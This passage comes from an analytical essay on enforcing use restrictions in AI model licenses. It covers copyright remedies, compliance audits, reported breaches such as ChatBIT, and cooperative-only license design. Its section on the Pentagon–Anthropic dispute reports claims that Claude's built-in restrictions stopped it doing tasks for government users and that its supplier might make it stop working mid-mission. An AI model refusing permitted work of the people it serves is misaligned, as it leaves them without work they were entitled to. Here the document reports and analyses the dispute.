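French courts at first held that Entr'Ouvert could sue only for breach of contract, because French law does not normally let one party to a contract sue the other in tort for breaching it. In a different case in 2019, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a licensee who breaks a license term about the owner's copyright can be liable for infringement, and that the owner must have the remedies EU law provides. France's highest civil court applied that ruling to Entr'Ouvert's case in 2022. In February 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal found that Orange had infringed Entr'Ouvert's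 copyright and ordered it to pay €500,000 for lost income and €150,000 for moral harm.

Breaking the GPL can be infringement in France, and courts there can award substantial damages over free software when a paid version exists. The courts in Orange's case did not consider a term about who owns the licensee. Orange broke terms on modifying and distributing Lasso, which are acts that copyright covers, so a French judge could still treat a clause about voting rights or wages differently.

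EU law also limits what a licensor can do after selling a copy. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a copyright owner who permanently licenses a copy of a program for a fee that reflects the copy's value cannot prevent its resale. The owner's right to control distribution of that copy is "exhausted". If a worker cooperative pays €2,000 for a permanent copy of a program sold only to cooperatives, it could probably resell that copy to an investor-owned company, as long as it made any copy it kept unusable. The buyer could run the program but not make extra copies to sell.

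A free download involves no such fee, so the rule probably does not apply to most cooperative-only software, though this is unsettled. A developer who wants to charge cooperatives a small amount could avoid the issue by renting the software for a limited period.

### Why hosted access is easier to control

A provider that runs the model on its own computers can avoid most of these disputes. Customers never receive the weights, so the provider does not need a copyright in them. Customers also have no copy to resell, and no later recipient can claim not to have seen the license. Customers usually have to create an account and accept the terms, which gives the provider a contract with an identifiable party.

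The provider can also act without going to court. If a customer stops being worker-owned, the provider can close the account, and the customer has to sue to get it back. A licensor of downloaded weights has to learn of the change, sue, and persuade a judge that the term is enforceable. A government's immunity does not stop a provider from ending service to it, though a government has other ways to respond, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

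Hosting a model does not make every term enforceable. Henderson and Lemley note that a provider's right to refuse customers does not entitle it to impose any condition it likes on those it accepts, and they doubt that a court would uphold a ban on competing. If the provider lets people use the model without logging in, it may have no contract with them. U.S. computer-crime law is no substitute for a contract, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people who are allowed to use a system do not commit hacking merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The provider's legal position is much stronger against people who get around a login or a closed account.

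Providers also have little control over who uses a model's answers. They generally claim no ownership of the answers, and a customer can pass them on to someone who hasn't agreed to the provider's terms. For example, a worker cooperative with a valid account could write a report with the model's help and sell it to a bank. The provider could prohibit this in the cooperative's contract and cancel the account if it found out, but it would probably have no claim against the bank for reading the report.

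## What has happened when the restrictions were broken or refused?

Breaches of these licenses hardly ever reach court. The evidence about them comes mainly from two audits of public repositories and a few news reports. The best-documented conflict began when the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon) refused to accept Anthropic's limits on the use of its model Claude. The two sides went to court over what the Pentagon did next.

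### How often license terms get lost

The larger audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected the license labels of about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. To find out where people used the models, the researchers searched GitHub for Python files that contained the name of any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". A name can also appear in a comment, so they kept only code that matched one of about 11,000 patterns for running a model. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 software projects. Each link between a model and a project counts as one transition, so a project that uses three models counts three times.

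A scanning program then identified the licenses in each project's files, and the researchers' own rules flagged conflicting combinations. For models with use restrictions, the most important rule required a project to include the model's original terms, even if the project's code has a different license. The rules flagged 128,568 of 362,424 transitions, or 35.5%. In 109,214 of them, a project under a permissive license used a model under a license written for machine learning, the category that covers use restrictions. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept the models' terms.

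Some of these transitions may not be breaches. Suppose a student writes a program that makes birthday cards with Stable Diffusion and publishes it under the MIT license. The program may refer to the model only by name and download the weights from Hugging Face when it runs. OpenRAIL-M requires people to pass on the restrictions when they distribute the model or a derivative, and the student has arguably distributed neither. The audit does not separate projects like this from ones that include the weights or host the model for others.

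The result also depends heavily on that one rule. Without the 109,214 transitions from machine-learning licenses to permissive ones, the audit's figure would fall to about 5%. The researchers also applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same transitions, and found conflicts in only 3.2% under the European Commission's rules and 1.1% under those from an earlier study. The older rules were designed for ordinary software and don't cover use restrictions, so the low figures aren't evidence of compliance.

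Jewitt and colleagues think that developers treat models like simple software libraries and choose a permissive license out of habit. Their software could suggest a suitable license for 86.4% of the flagged transitions, which fits carelessness better than deliberate evasion. But the audit covers only popular models and public Python code, and a company that wanted to evade a restriction would probably not publish its code.

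Leaving out a license clause is also different from using the model for a forbidden purpose. The birthday cards harm nobody, while a contractor could keep every license file and still use the model to screen asylum seekers, which BigScience's license prohibits. The omission mainly affects the next user, who may never learn that a restriction exists.

A second audit by some of the same researchers, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), tested compliance with a much easier obligation. The permissive MIT, Apache and BSD licenses require copies to include the license text and copyright notice. The researchers traced datasets to the models trained on them and then to GitHub applications, and kept the chains in which the dataset, model and application were each labeled with one of these licenses. They counted the license text as present if a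 scanner matched at least 90% of it.

| Type of work | Number audited | Full license text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, only seven had both the license text and a notice. One widely used model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lacked the license text, so the developers of the 907 applications in the sample that include it could not have copied the text from the model. Where a model had both, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved the model's notice.

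The researchers suspect that the design of the websites explains much of the gap. Programmers on GitHub expect a separate license file, while on Hugging Face the license is a label on the model's description page. The sample is unusual because the audit could trace only models that declare their training datasets, and only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face do. The search also missed a few license files, but far too few to change the result.

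Jewitt and colleagues warn that using a model without its license text may fall outside the license and expose people to lawsuits. That risk seems remote for permissively licensed models, since a developer who labeled a model "MIT" would have trouble suing someone for relying on the label. A missing text would matter more for a RAIL, because "OpenRAIL" can refer to several licenses with different lists of forbidden uses, while the MIT license is nearly always the same and easy to look up. The audit did not cover RAILs, so it is unknown how many models under those licenses include the text.

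### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known reported breach of a use restriction concerns Meta's ban on military uses of Llama. In November 2024, Reuters's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* described a paper published that June by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of which belonged to the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers had built a chatbot called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters.

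Chinese researchers linked to the army fine-tuned Meta's Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Mobile World Live's *Chinese researchers employ Meta AI Llama model* reported that the resulting tool, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. The researchers' own paper is good evidence that they adapted the model for military purposes, but much weaker evidence that soldiers ever used ChatBIT, because the paper did not specify the tool's exact applications.

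Meta responded that military use violated its terms, but it had little control over copies already in circulation. A lawsuit against a foreign army's research institute would have been slow and probably pointless. In a 2025 commentary on the case, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, called enforcement of the military ban a continuing challenge.

### Image models and the Kimi display clause

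People have also used image models for things their licenses forbid. In May 2024, the U.S. Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. The model's OpenRAIL license forbids exploiting minors, so this conduct, if proved, would break the license as well as the law. Investigators learned of it after Instagram reported the man's account. Prosecutors relied on federal obscenity law, which applies regardless of a model's license, and the license played no visible part in the case. This may be typical of the worst misuse, since a user willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about losing a license.

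One suspected breach of a commercial condition involved Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2, and its launch material did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor confirmed the connection and said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 and its own training for the rest.

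K2.5's public license had the same display rule and thresholds as Kimi K2's, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month, which is over four times the rule's revenue threshold. If Cursor used the model under the public license, it probably had to display Kimi's name.

But Moonshot congratulated Cursor rather than accusing it of anything. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot explained that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace the terms of a public license, so the missing name was not necessarily a breach. The partnership's terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they required Cursor to credit Kimi. The incident is better evidence that users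 can recognize a hidden base model than that a large company ignored a license.

### Why there are no reports about cooperative licenses

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a violation of Coopyleft, the Anti-Capitalist license or the Hippocratic License. That is weak evidence that users comply, because most violations would leave no public trace. An investor-owned company could use a program under the Anti-Capitalist license for its internal accounts for years without the author finding out. An author who did find out might send a private email or do nothing, since a lawsuit costs far more than a volunteer could expect to win.

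The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no company has broken these licenses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies had broken them ten times and that each breach had an independent 2% chance of becoming public. The chance of no reports would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, compared with 100% if there had been no breaches. The lack of reports is better evidence that violations are not very common, because with 200 breaches the chance of no reports would be only about 2%.

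The likelihood of discovery also varies between the licenses. CoopCycle has member cooperatives in many cities, and its couriers might notice if a local competitor's app looked like their own. Breaches of version 2.1 of the Hippocratic License are harder to find. They may also be rare for its most popular packages, which draw maps and replay web requests in tests, because companies would seldom use those functions to violate somebody's rights. ChatBIT became known because its developers published a paper, and Composer 2 because its developers left traces that users could see, but a more careful violator might have avoided both.

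### The Pentagon rejects Anthropic's terms

Anthropic had more control over its product than these licensors, because it trains every new version of Claude and negotiates directly with large customers. It had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline of the dispute on the later court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

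The dispute was about uses that the law allows but Anthropic does not. Under Hegseth's term, only Congress and the courts would limit what the military did with Claude, whereas Anthropic's term would add limits set by a private supplier.

On March 3, Hegseth determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk", a finding under laws meant to protect the government from compromised technology. The Pentagon could have simply ended the relationship and bought another model. On March 6, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Its contractors also could not use Claude in their work for the department. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* values the collapsed contract at $200 million.

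The government's main argument was about reliability. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which media reports connected to the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". A commander who depends on Claude has good reason to worry that its supplier might decide partway through a mission that the mission breaks its terms.

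Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and denied having a "back door or remote 'kill switch'". It argued that the law did not authorize the exclusion, that the department had skipped the required notice, and that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its views on AI safety.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under the first law, a military procurement statute. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. But the government could not label the company a security risk, order other agencies to cut ties with it, or tell military contractors to stop unrelated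 business with it. Lin found these measures were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

Under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. The act's definition of a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt or deny its function. The majority held that a supplier can do this without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

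The judges noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The lack of a kill switch did not reassure them, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot use old versions forever. They also rejected the free-speech claim because, in their view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

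Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so Henderson read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions and enforced them openly. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a security threat.

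The majority argues persuasively that a military customer needs to know whether its software will work, but this is mainly a reason not to buy Claude. Its reading of "manipulate" is hard to limit to Anthropic, since all the major AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. The act does limit the Secretary's power in another way, by requiring a finding that excluding the product is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The majority accepted a complete break because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

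The government's reasoning fits a model that its developer keeps updating better than it fits one whose weights the customer has downloaded. The licensor of a RAIL model, for example, could not change a copy on the Pentagon's computers. The government's case for treating the supplier as a risk therefore centered on the same control that makes a supplier's restrictions effective.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first law, which defines supply chain risk more narrowly, so both rulings can stand for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling.

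The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence of how the court tends to rule, and judges are often more cautious about national security. Until the court acts, the exclusion remains in force.

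Anthropic's refusal lost it the Pentagon's business, but other government customers kept buying Claude. On October 27 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, agreed to a 40% discount on Claude for government customers, including states and local governments. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 government organizations use Claude, and that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

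### Procurement rules on "any lawful use"

For a while, civilian agencies seemed likely to adopt the Pentagon's position too. GSA's first draft of a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), became public in March. It would have given agencies an "irrevocable" license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the supplier's commercial license terms. The law firm Venable connected this wording to the Anthropic dispute in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

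The draft also prohibited systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. This went further than the license for lawful purposes. Under that license alone, the supplier could still have trained its model to decline certain tasks, even though the agency had permission to use the model for them. The second provision would have required the supplier to remove those refusals.

The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June version dropped both provisions. GSA issued the final clause in the fall, effective October 19, and can apply it before the formal rulemaking takes place. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause's main requirements and does not mention a return of the lawful-use license. The government may test a model for bias, safety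 and other qualities, and may suspend its use at any time. Suppliers must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, so the agency appears to want at least some of the restrictions that the March draft might have removed.

The final clause overrides any terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier's ban on mass surveillance would therefore probably still bind a civilian agency if nothing in the clause or the rest of the contract contradicts it. Under the March wording, the agency could have ignored the ban whenever the surveillance was legal.

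## Could access to an AI model depend on how the licensee is governed?

No published license appears to reserve an AI model for worker-controlled organizations, though a small project's license could easily go unnoticed. A drafter could write one using existing methods, such as the eligibility tests in cooperative licenses and the checks that hosting companies make on their customers. Its usefulness would depend on what the licensor wants the condition to achieve.

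### What is the condition for?

In *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*, Mitchell objected that the cooperative form is only a proxy for ethical behavior. The proxy is useful only if cooperatives behave more ethically than other organizations. A programmers' cooperative that helps landlords track tenants would pass any test of worker ownership, but that would not help the tenants.

The objection is strong if the licensor wants to prevent misuse, but many supporters of cooperative licenses have a different goal. The explanation that comes with *The Anti-Capitalist Software License* treats "the organization of software labor" as more important than the availability of source code. Someone who believes that people should govern their own workplaces values worker control for its own sake, whether or not it predicts misuse.

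There is some evidence that worker control changes a workplace. Benveniste compared firms bought out by their workers with similar firms that also restructured but kept conventional owners. In the worker-run firms, the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to median pay fell by 8.1%, and the firms were 33.8% more likely to have no managers at all. Weekly wages fell by 9.3%, but potential dividends made up the difference. Employment dropped sharply at first, but the effect disappeared after three years.

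Another reply is based on reciprocity. Mitchell's *This Mess We're In* quotes Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who wanted copyleft to "give other cooperators an advantage of their own". The P2P Foundation's *CopyFair License* gives the example of an indigenous community that shares its knowledge of medicinal herbs. Under an ordinary open license, outside firms could run the herb business and share none of the profit. But a governance test does not measure reciprocity. By cooperators, Stallman meant people who shared code, whoever employed them. A worker-control rule would give the model to a cooperative that shares nothing and deny it to a company that publishes all its improvements.

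A licensor may also want to help cooperatives. In *Co-operative Software Licenses*, a discussion on a forum for technology cooperatives, Chris argues that relying on big technology companies undermines the autonomy cooperatives are supposed to have. A model reserved for cooperatives would address this best if they could run it themselves, because if they used it on a provider's computers, they would still depend on a supplier that could cut them off.

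Finally, a condition might spread control of a powerful technology. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* pursues this aim by proposing that AI companies give employees, users and other affected people more say in company decisions. A condition on customers does less, because the licensor still decides how to train the model and when to withdraw it. Releasing the weights gives licensees some control, since a cooperative can then modify and keep its copy, but it also makes the condition hard to enforce.

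### Does governance predict conduct?

If the aim is to prevent misuse, it matters whether worker-controlled organizations behave better than others. No study appears to have compared how cooperatives and other companies use AI, so the evidence is about other kinds of conduct.

The broadest evidence is about independent directors. In *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (2019), Neville, Byron and colleagues combined 135 studies from more than 20 countries and found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct, such as accounting fraud or price-fixing. According to Lehigh University's *First Global Meta-Analysis of Board Independence*, the link was strongest for independent audit committees, which oversee financial reporting and compliance. This correlation doesn't show that independent boards prevent misconduct, because honest companies may be more willing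 to appoint outsiders.

These findings do not support requiring workers to control the board, and they may count slightly against it. A director is independent only if they have no other substantive relationship with the company, so an employee never qualifies, and a worker cooperative whose members fill every seat has no independent directors.

Research on worker directors has better methods but studies different outcomes. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, describe a German reform that exempted stock corporations incorporated after August 10, 1994 from a requirement to give workers a third of the board seats. With a colleague, they compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 4%. Companies with worker seats had, if anything,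 slightly more capital per worker. In Finland, a 1991 reform had small positive effects on wages.

Neither reform gave workers a majority on the board, so shareholders could outvote them. Jäger and Schoefer suggest this as one reason the effects were small. The studies therefore cannot show what workers would do if they controlled the board. The studies also did not cover misconduct.

The evidence on employee ownership relates more directly to harm. *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time* (Palis and Kruse, 2024) reports that American workplaces with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs), which hold company shares for the staff, had 9–13% fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. Among 374 companies that adopted a plan between 2016 and 2019, the injury and illness rate fell significantly in the second year. The results are preliminary, and 44% of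 the ESOP workplaces belonged to five large companies, including Walmart and Target, whose workers do not control the board.

Lee and colleagues found that broad employee share ownership was associated with better environmental performance at listed U.S. companies between 2009 and 2016. Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson (2026), in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, concluded that employee representatives in Germany can be an important voice for environmental change. Their method looks for combinations of factors across companies and does not estimate how much less likely a worker-controlled company is to cause harm.

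This evidence only weakly supports using worker control to predict misuse of AI. Employees have an obvious reason to prevent injuries at work, and they may live near a river their factory pollutes. They have less reason to protect strangers whom a customer wants to track.

### The closest proposals

Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, and Primavera De Filippi, who had worked on the Commons Reciprocity License, came closest to proposing a condition of this kind for models. Their *Collaboration Monsters for AI* describes a Copyfair License for creative works, software, datasets and model weights. The material would stay freely available, but licensors could make its use subject to principles of fairness and reciprocity.

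The license relies on a special European right that protects investment in databases to cover model weights. This right probably does not cover them, because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing on its own. Kahle and De Filippi also propose an alliance in which outside organizations would share computing power or data only with those who follow the alliance's charter. Such a charter could require worker control, though they do not suggest this.

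*A Viral License for AI Safety* proposes a copyleft-style license that would make code and models available only to developers who commit to certain safety practices. Mitchell's *Ethical Subcommons Starter Kit* (2019) offers a general method for building a shared pool of software around an ethical concern, and mentions ethical AI development as a possible use. Both proposals concern what developers do, regardless of who governs them.

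### A sample clause

A clause that required worker control might read:

> The Licensee may use the Model only while its Workers elect, and can remove, members who hold more than half of the votes on its Governing Body. A Worker is anyone who has worked for the Licensee for at least six months, under any kind of contract. The Licensee must give the Licensor 21 days' notice before any change that would end this majority. It then has 180 days to restore the majority or stop using the Model.

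The clause sets no rule about profits, so a French SCOP could keep a reserve without losing its license. A new employee on a six-month trial would not affect eligibility either.

The clause should define "Governing Body" as the body that appoints and dismisses the people in charge, because company law varies. Large German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints it. In those with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders have the tie-breaking vote, so these companies would narrowly fail to qualify. If "Governing Body" meant the executive board, even a worker cooperative with two boards could fail, because its workers elect only the supervisory board. The definition also needs to cover small cooperatives that make decisions at a meeting of all members, and freelancers, who have no board.

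A license is hard to apply if it doesn't define which organizations qualify. The Esethu license for isiXhosa recordings waives its commercial fee for "African entities" without defining them. *The Esethu Framework* explains that the drafters counted a company as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its "largest shareholding is African". Suppose a Nigerian founder owns 40% of a London company and two American funds own 30% each. The founder is the largest single shareholder, but Americans own more in total, so it is still unclear whether the company qualifies.

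A licensor could use two public records as a first filter for applicants. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority registers cooperative societies and publishes their rules. The .coop internet domain is open to cooperatives, their associations and organizations that cooperatives control, and its operator checks eligibility. Neither is a test of worker control. A shoppers' cooperative can have a .coop address and no employees on its board, while many British worker cooperatives are ordinary companies and do not appear in the register of societies.

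Registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, are more useful for ruling applicants out than for confirming that they qualify. An outside investor with 60% would appear in Britain's register and would normally disqualify the applicant. But nobody exceeds the register's 25% threshold in either a cooperative with ten equal members or a company with ten equal investors. These records have also become harder to obtain. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to such registers in 2022, and the U.S. Treasury exempted American companies from federal ownership reporting in 2025.

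Applicants would have to supply their bylaws, a list of shareholders and the results of their last board election. The licensor would also need to know who could vote, since a company could let 12 managers vote and exclude 200 drivers.

The documents a licensee submits describe how it is governed on one day. The licensor could ask for them again every year, but most boards change slowly, so it would usually find no change. Workers are an easier source of information because they know whether they had a vote. A licensor could publish the names of its licensees and let their employees report problems in confidence. Some shams would still go undetected, since a founder might let workers elect the board but keep real control through a loan that the company cannot repay.

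### When control changes: the example of OpenAI

An organization can change greatly after receiving access. Suppose someone had licensed a dataset to OpenAI in 2015 because it was a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission) in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company's shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

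Whether the company qualifies depends on the wording of the hypothetical license. If only a nonprofit could use the data, the subsidiary would never have qualified. If a nonprofit had to own more than half of the user, the company would not qualify today. If a nonprofit had to choose most of the user's board, the company would still qualify, because the Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time.

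The Foundation's power comes from special shares called Class N stock. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. A control test therefore describes this structure better than an ownership test does. A control test has limits too, because at first all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the board was largely supervised by its own members.

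OpenAI originally planned a larger change. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. That proposal would have ended even a license conditioned on nonprofit control. OpenAI revised it after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened.

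The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI is a better model for the sample clause than an annual check. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or an amendment that weakens its right to appoint directors. The notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. A licensor could copy these terms, but it has no public authority, so a licensee that ignored them would risk only losing its license and being sued.

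The same agreement has a protection that seems to be missing from the sample clause. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before issuing other shares that vote on directors or before amending its charter in ways that particularly harm the Class N shares. Without similar protection, investors could let workers elect a majority of directors, wait until the company gets the license, and then change the bylaws at the next shareholders' meeting.

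Strict rules about control can make it harder for honest cooperatives to borrow. If a cooperative fails to repay a loan and the bank takes it over, the business might soon lose access to its AI model. A bank may therefore charge more interest or refuse to lend.

### Contractors, resellers and remedies

The *Great Minds* decision suggests that a worker cooperative could usually have an ordinary cloud company run the model for it. A cooperative that works for somebody else is harder to deal with. A design cooperative with five members might earn 90% of its income from one bank, either because it is a small business with a good client or because the bank set it up to get the model. A limit on income from any one outside client would stop the bank's scheme, but it would also penalize a new cooperative that had just won its first large contract. A better rule would let the cooperative sell finished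 work but forbid it to give clients direct access to the model or control over its use.

Resellers would have to collect the same documents as the licensor, or send customers to it for approval.

Ending the license can also punish workers for what their managers did. If managers cancel a board election, the workers lose their majority and then their access to the model. A licensor could instead charge the commercial price from the day the licensee stopped qualifying. This would protect people's jobs and give a court a figure for damages.

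The table compares how the six steps would work for downloaded weights and for hosted access.

| Step | Downloaded weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The text has to settle hard cases in advance | The provider can publish decisions and update its terms |
| Proof at entry | Often just a box that the user ticks; anyone can pass on a copy | The provider can require documents before opening an account |
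| Monitoring | The licensor may not know who has the model | The provider can suspend accounts that do not renew their proof |
| Change of control | The licensee still has a working copy | The provider can end access, if it learns of the change |
| Contractors and resellers | Copies can spread without the licensor's knowledge | The provider can limit logins, but a reseller may hide the customer |
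| Remedy | A lawsuit, perhaps without a copyright in the weights | Closing the account or charging the full price |

### Comparing two aims with invented numbers

The best rule depends on the aim, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply for a model, and 100 of them are worker cooperatives. If 2% of the cooperatives and 5% of the others would misuse the model, then 47 applicants (2 + 45) would misuse it and 953 would not. The assumed difference is generous to cooperatives, since no study supports one that large.

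The licensor could admit only cooperatives, or it could screen conduct by reviewing each applicant's record and plans. Suppose this screen catches 60% of misusers and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless applicants. For comparison, the table includes a lottery that admits 100 applicants at random.

| Rule | Misusers stopped (of 47) | Harmless applicants refused (of 953) | Harmless cooperatives admitted (of 98) | Other organizations admitted (of 900) |
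|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives only | 45 | 855 | 98 | 0 |
| Lottery for 100 places | 42 | 858 | 10 | 90 |
| Conduct screen | 28 | 48 | 93 | 830 |
| Cooperatives only, plus conduct screen | 46 | 860 | 93 | 0 |

The cooperative-only rule stops almost all of the misusers, but mostly because it turns away 90% of the applicants. The lottery stops only about three fewer. The cooperative-only rule also turns away 19 harmless applicants for each misuser it stops, compared with fewer than two for the conduct screen.

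A licensor who only wants to prevent misuse should therefore prefer the conduct screen, unless stopping one more misuser is worth refusing about 48 more harmless applicants. It might be worth that for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon. But the licensor could then make the conduct screen stricter, which would probably work better than screening applicants by who elects their board.

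If the aim is to favor cooperatives, the cooperative-only rule is meant to refuse the 855 harmless companies. The conduct screen doesn't favor cooperatives, because they make up about a tenth of the organizations it admits, the same share as among the applicants. The cooperative-only rule gives all the cooperatives access that their 900 competitors lack. Adding the conduct screen to it would stop about one of the two misusing cooperatives and wrongly refuse about five harmless ones, which might be a reasonable trade-off.

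### Evasion and substitution

The example assumes that nobody sets up a cooperative just to get the model. In Britain, as few as three people can register a cooperative society. Suppose 10 of the excluded misusers and 10 of the excluded harmless companies create shell cooperatives. The rule would then admit 120 organizations, of which 12 (10%) would misuse the model, compared with 4.7% of all the original applicants. Far fewer misusers would get the model than with no rule, but approval would no longer be a sign of good conduct.

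A licensor could require a year of operation, a minimum number of paid workers, and information about who finances the organization. These rules would make shell organizations more expensive to set up, but three people starting a genuine cooperative would also have to wait a year for a model that might help them survive that year. If an existing company really hands control to its workers to get the model, a licensor who wants more cooperatives would count that as a success.

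Refused applicants can also use an unrestricted model, such as Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* describes OpenMDW, a license for models that likewise doesn't restrict their use. If 80% of the 45 misusers in the example found an equally useful model elsewhere, the cooperative-only rule would prevent misuse by only nine. The other companies could also switch to such a model, and the cooperatives would then lose most of their advantage.

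The rule would have more effect on a specialized model with no good substitute. For instance, a federation of courier cooperatives could train an Apache-licensed model further on its members' delivery records and reserve the new version for those members. The Apache license allows different terms for modified versions. Competitors could still use the original model, but without the delivery records. Developers of the most capable general models are less likely to adopt such a rule because they depend on revenue from ordinary companies.

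### Who decides hard cases?

A governance condition, like a rule of conduct, needs a process for settling disputes. If a cooperative relies on freelancers for half its work, someone has to decide which of them count as workers and whether they could really vote. A licensor that decides alone can act quickly, but it may favor a large customer or use the rule against a critic.

ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, has a policy that lets people challenge a .coop registration before an outside panel on the ground that the holder is not eligible. A license could similarly let workers or competitors bring evidence against a licensee to an independent panel. Federations of cooperatives would have the right expertise to judge these cases, but their members might benefit from excluding a rival.

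A government could also certify organizations. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Promote Ownership by Workers for Economic Recovery (POWER) Act* (2025) suggests that the state certify worker-owned firms with good labor standards. It leaves open who would run the program, what standards would apply, and how to measure and enforce compliance. A licensor would hope to avoid these questions by relying on a certificate.

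### Alternatives

Use restrictions address misuse more directly than governance requirements do. A ban on tracking tenants, for example, applies equally to a cooperative and a company with outside shareholders, so it does not favor cooperatives. A provider that hosts the model can look for signs of such tracking.

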